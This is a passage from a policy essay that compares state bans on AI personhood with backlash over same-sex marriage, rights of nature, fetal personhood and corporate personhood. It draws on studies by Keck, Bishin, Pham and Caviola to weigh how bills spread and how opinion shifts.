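Keck (2009), in *Beyond Backlash*, accepts that court victories mobilise opponents but says that critics count only the losses. He compared state laws in May 1993, when Hawaii's supreme court first threatened to legalise same-sex marriage, with those in November 2008. Over that period, the number of states that banned job discrimination over sexual orientation rose from 8 to 20, and the number that gave health benefits to state employees' same-sex partners rose from none to 15. The number that treated consensual sodomy as a crime fell from 23 to none.

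In the same period, 45 states banned recognition of same-sex marriage. Utah's legislature was the first to act, as it nearly was on AI personhood. No state had recognised such marriages before the lawsuits began, so Keck points out that the statutory bans "effected no actual change of policy". The 27 constitutional bans did more harm. Many of them also ruled out civil unions, or arguably did, and they endangered benefits that some couples already had in at least eight states.

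The bans on AI personhood likewise took no existing rights away from any AI system. Counting such laws therefore overstates the immediate damage to the cause, though a ban can make later change harder. An ordinary statute is a much smaller obstacle than a constitutional amendment, which a legislature cannot repeal by itself.

Keck also describes how an ambitious demand can make a smaller one look moderate. After the Hawaii ruling, legislators who had ignored limited benefits for same-sex couples began treating them as a compromise. Something similar may have happened at Utah's Senate hearing, where Michael Kennedy opposed personhood for the Great Salt Lake but suggested that the lake could have some substantive rights. The legislature has not granted those rights, however. A demand for AI personhood could just as easily lead legislators to reject AI welfare rules because they see them as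 a first step towards personhood.

His other main explanation is that granting rights creates people who will defend them. More than 6,000 same-sex couples married in Massachusetts in the first eight months, and many then lobbied against a constitutional amendment that would have ended such marriages. Legislators abandoned the amendment in 2007. A river cannot lobby, and an AI system cannot do so officially, although a company could easily have one write to legislators. An AI system's users and owners are more likely to defend its rights, as the married couples defended theirs.

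The two scholars disagree less than their conclusions suggest. By 2011 Klarman thought the Massachusetts ruling might have brought same-sex marriage closer in the long run, despite the immediate reaction. A few years of hostile legislation are therefore a poor predictor of how a dispute will end.

### Did the public turn, or did organised opponents?

Bishin and colleagues use "backlash" more narrowly, for a large and lasting shift of opinion against a group or policy after some event threatens the status quo. No one has measured such a shift in response to rights of nature, so no one has shown that they caused a backlash by that definition.

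In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) looked for a backlash over gay rights. They recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each a made-up news story. One version said a state court had legalised gay marriage, another said the legislature had done so, and a third described a gay pride parade. A control group read about gun control. The participants then answered questions about gay marriage, how much the issue mattered to them and how warmly they felt towards gay people.

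The stories about gay rights did not make people more hostile, not even evangelical Christians or those who strongly favour social hierarchy. In the days after the Supreme Court decided two prominent cases in favour of same-sex couples in June 2013, the researchers gave the control version to a new sample and again found no backlash.

The experiment's participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who do not represent the country, and answers given minutes after reading a story cannot reveal a lasting change. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015) argues that other survey data rule out an unrepresentative sample as the explanation for its results. It also rules out the possibility that backlash happens only when an issue is new. But it leaves open whether opinion might turn against other groups, and Klarman's death penalty figures look like the kind of shift it failed to find. Some earlier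 polls also showed a dip in support for legal gay relationships after court rulings. The experiment is good evidence about gay marriage around 2013 but weaker evidence about AI.

If opinion did not shift, something else must explain why Iowa's voters removed three state supreme court justices in 2010, the year after the court legalised same-sex marriage. In their 2020 article, Bishin and colleagues attribute this to elite mobilization, in which leaders of organised groups rouse people who already agree with them. Six contributions totalling about $991,000 funded the campaign. Only about 1 percent of the money came from within the state, compared with almost 62 percent in similar judicial elections elsewhere. Organisers also got 834 pastors to sign a petition against the justices. The researchers' 2021 book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, identifies white evangelicals as the main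 organisers of such opposition.

The theory may be too broad, because the researchers' "elites" include national donors but also local pastors, candidates' volunteers and activist churchgoers. Almost any organised opposition would fit it. The researchers admit that it is hard to devise a test that would decisively distinguish the backlash they describe from a genuine popular one.

The idea that organized interests, more than the public, drive backlash still fits the rights-of-nature laws fairly well. Farming interests raised the issue in Idaho, and surveys in Utah showed no sign of a public revolt against rights for the Great Salt Lake. Opponents in Toledo, like those in Iowa, relied on very large contributions, in Toledo's case chiefly from BP, but the Toledo opponents lost the vote. The most likely explanation is that Toledo's voters already wanted cleaner water, while only about 27 percent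 of Iowans had agreed with the marriage ruling. A campaign against AI personhood would probably find voters more like Iowa's, because few people seem to want legal rights for chatbots.

### How bills travel between states

Organised groups can spread a bill quickly. In January 1996 conservative organisations formed the National Campaign to Protect Marriage to write and promote state laws against same-sex marriage. By the end of the year 41 states had considered such a bill, according to Bishin and colleagues. Bills that deny personhood or consciousness to AI have reached about twelve states in more than four years. Smith, Caviola and Alexander found signs of coordination between those states and almost no organised opposition, so the bills have probably spread more slowly for lack of urgency.

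Copying is common in AI legislation generally. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, with model texts written by interest groups. A handful each year resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Bills resembling one linked to the software company Workday were much rarer in 2025 than in 2024.

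The fall in Workday copies is a reason not to assume that personhood bills will keep spreading, since a text can circulate widely while somebody is promoting it and then fade. About 30 percent of the bills in the study dealt with setting up task forces, and legislators respond to AI far more often by studying it than by ruling on its status. Pham and colleagues reasonably left out budget bills because these cover so many subjects, but the same rule would miss a measure like Ohio's 2019 ban on lawsuits by nature, which legislators put in a budget.

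Opponents of gay rights also tried to preempt local laws. In 1992 Colorado's voters approved a state constitutional amendment that prohibited laws protecting gay people from discrimination. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1996, and Keck thinks opponents would otherwise have copied it in other states. Florida's ban on local rights for nature works in a similar way. But the US Constitution guarantees equal protection to "any person", and no court has held that this includes a river or an AI system. Equal protection is therefore unlikely to stop bans on rights for nature or AI.

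### Embryos and companies

Two other disputes over personhood help explain why some campaigns succeed, and the first concerns embryos. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, legislators have proposed thirty-six bills to make fetuses legal persons, and at least six have passed, according to a law review article that Liebman cites. At least one in six is a respectable rate, since most bills fail. Their passage also suggests that a court ruling can open the way for laws that opponents of abortion had sought for decades.

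Such laws become harder to sustain when they disrupt something people use. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court held that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several fertility clinics stopped offering treatment, and within three weeks a legislature dominated by opponents of abortion had given clinics legal immunity. The immunity law removed the consequence voters objected to without settling whether an embryo is a child.

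The campaign against corporate personhood has faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. State legislatures and local councils have passed resolutions calling for a constitutional amendment to abolish it, but Congress has never proposed one. The resolutions are easy to pass because they change nothing by themselves. Two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states would have to approve an amendment, and businesses that depend on their legal rights would fight it.

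These disputes suggest that people's existing arrangements matter more than arguments about what a person is. Voters and businesses defend a status or service they already use and give much less attention to one that nobody has yet. If so, banning AI personhood is easy now because almost nobody relies on it. If companies run by AI agents became common, a legislature that wanted to abolish them would face opposition from their owners, customers and lenders.

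The stakes of abortion are much higher than those of any current dispute about AI, which weakens the comparison. Many people on each side of the abortion debate believe that the other side is doing grave harm to human beings. Disputes over AI could become as bitter only if many people came to believe that AI systems suffer, or that protecting them endangers humans.

### Forecasts of a divided society

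In *What Will Society Think About AI Consciousness?* (2025), Lucius Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch use the example of animals to consider what people will believe about AI. They point to psychological, social and economic influences on how people perceive the minds of other beings. In daily life, many people are sure that a dog has feelings but give little thought to those of a pig, and farmers have a financial reason to resist legal claims for their animals. An analogy like this can identify pressures on opinion but not how likely any outcome is.

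The example of animals suggests that agreement about consciousness would not settle the legal question. Most people accept that animals feel pain, and states punish cruelty, but American courts have refused to treat any animal as a person. Society might come to believe that some AI systems are conscious and pass modest welfare rules, but still treat them as property. Disagreement about animals has also lasted for generations without splitting the country, because few voters choose a candidate because of it. This is some evidence against the more dramatic forecasts of conflict over AI rights.

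But AI systems differ from animals in ways that could make opinion less stable. Unlike a pig, a chatbot can produce fluent requests for rights, and its developer can train it to make them or to stop. People also form attachments to chatbots that they do not form to farm animals. Opinion about AI could therefore change quickly after a company alters a popular product.

The other forecasts in this debate also rely on attitudes or analogy. In a survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), the median AI researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2034, and the median member of the US public gave 30 percent. Those estimates don't cover how voters will divide. Liebman's prediction that backlash is virtually inevitable has no time limit, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The clearest evidence on political division so far comes from legislative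 votes, which suggest less division over AI than over rivers, since many Democrats in Tennessee and Oklahoma voted with Republicans.

### How many independent cases are there?

A forecaster who counted each state's bill as a separate event would greatly overstate the evidence, because bills copied from the same source are not independent. Bills from at least ten states deny personhood to AI, but their texts seem to come from about four sources: Idaho's list, Utah's list, the AI-only text that Missouri and Ohio share, and Tennessee's definition.

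Some of the four sources are not fully independent either. Utah's legislators could read Idaho's law, and a few national groups and news outlets supplied examples to several states. Copying is evidence of what legislators find acceptable, because they had to choose the text and vote for it, but it is much weaker evidence of whether separate communities would have reached the same view on their own.

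The cases people study are also unrepresentative, and a study limited to famous conflicts will make conflict look inevitable. Reporters and lawyers write about Toledo because there was a fight. A town whose rights-of-nature ordinance has gone unchallenged for fifteen years attracts little attention, just as few people remember the quiet response to California's 1948 marriage ruling.

All the nonpersonhood statutes come from American states, where legislatures can overrule cities and easily copy one another's bills. In New Zealand and Spain, national parliaments granted legal status to nature, so opponents had no higher legislature to turn to. A European country deciding on the status of AI would have different institutions and probably different religious politics.

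AI's rapid change also complicates the comparison. Lake Erie changed little between Toledo's vote to give it rights and the Ohio legislature's ban on lawsuits on its behalf, but AI systems change while a bill waits for a hearing. Idaho's ban predates ChatGPT, whose release intensified efforts to regulate AI, according to Pham and colleagues. Missouri's legislators reintroduced their 2025 bill almost unchanged the following year, although the chatbots and agents it covered had changed considerably. A poll or vote from one session may concern products that their makers have replaced by the next.
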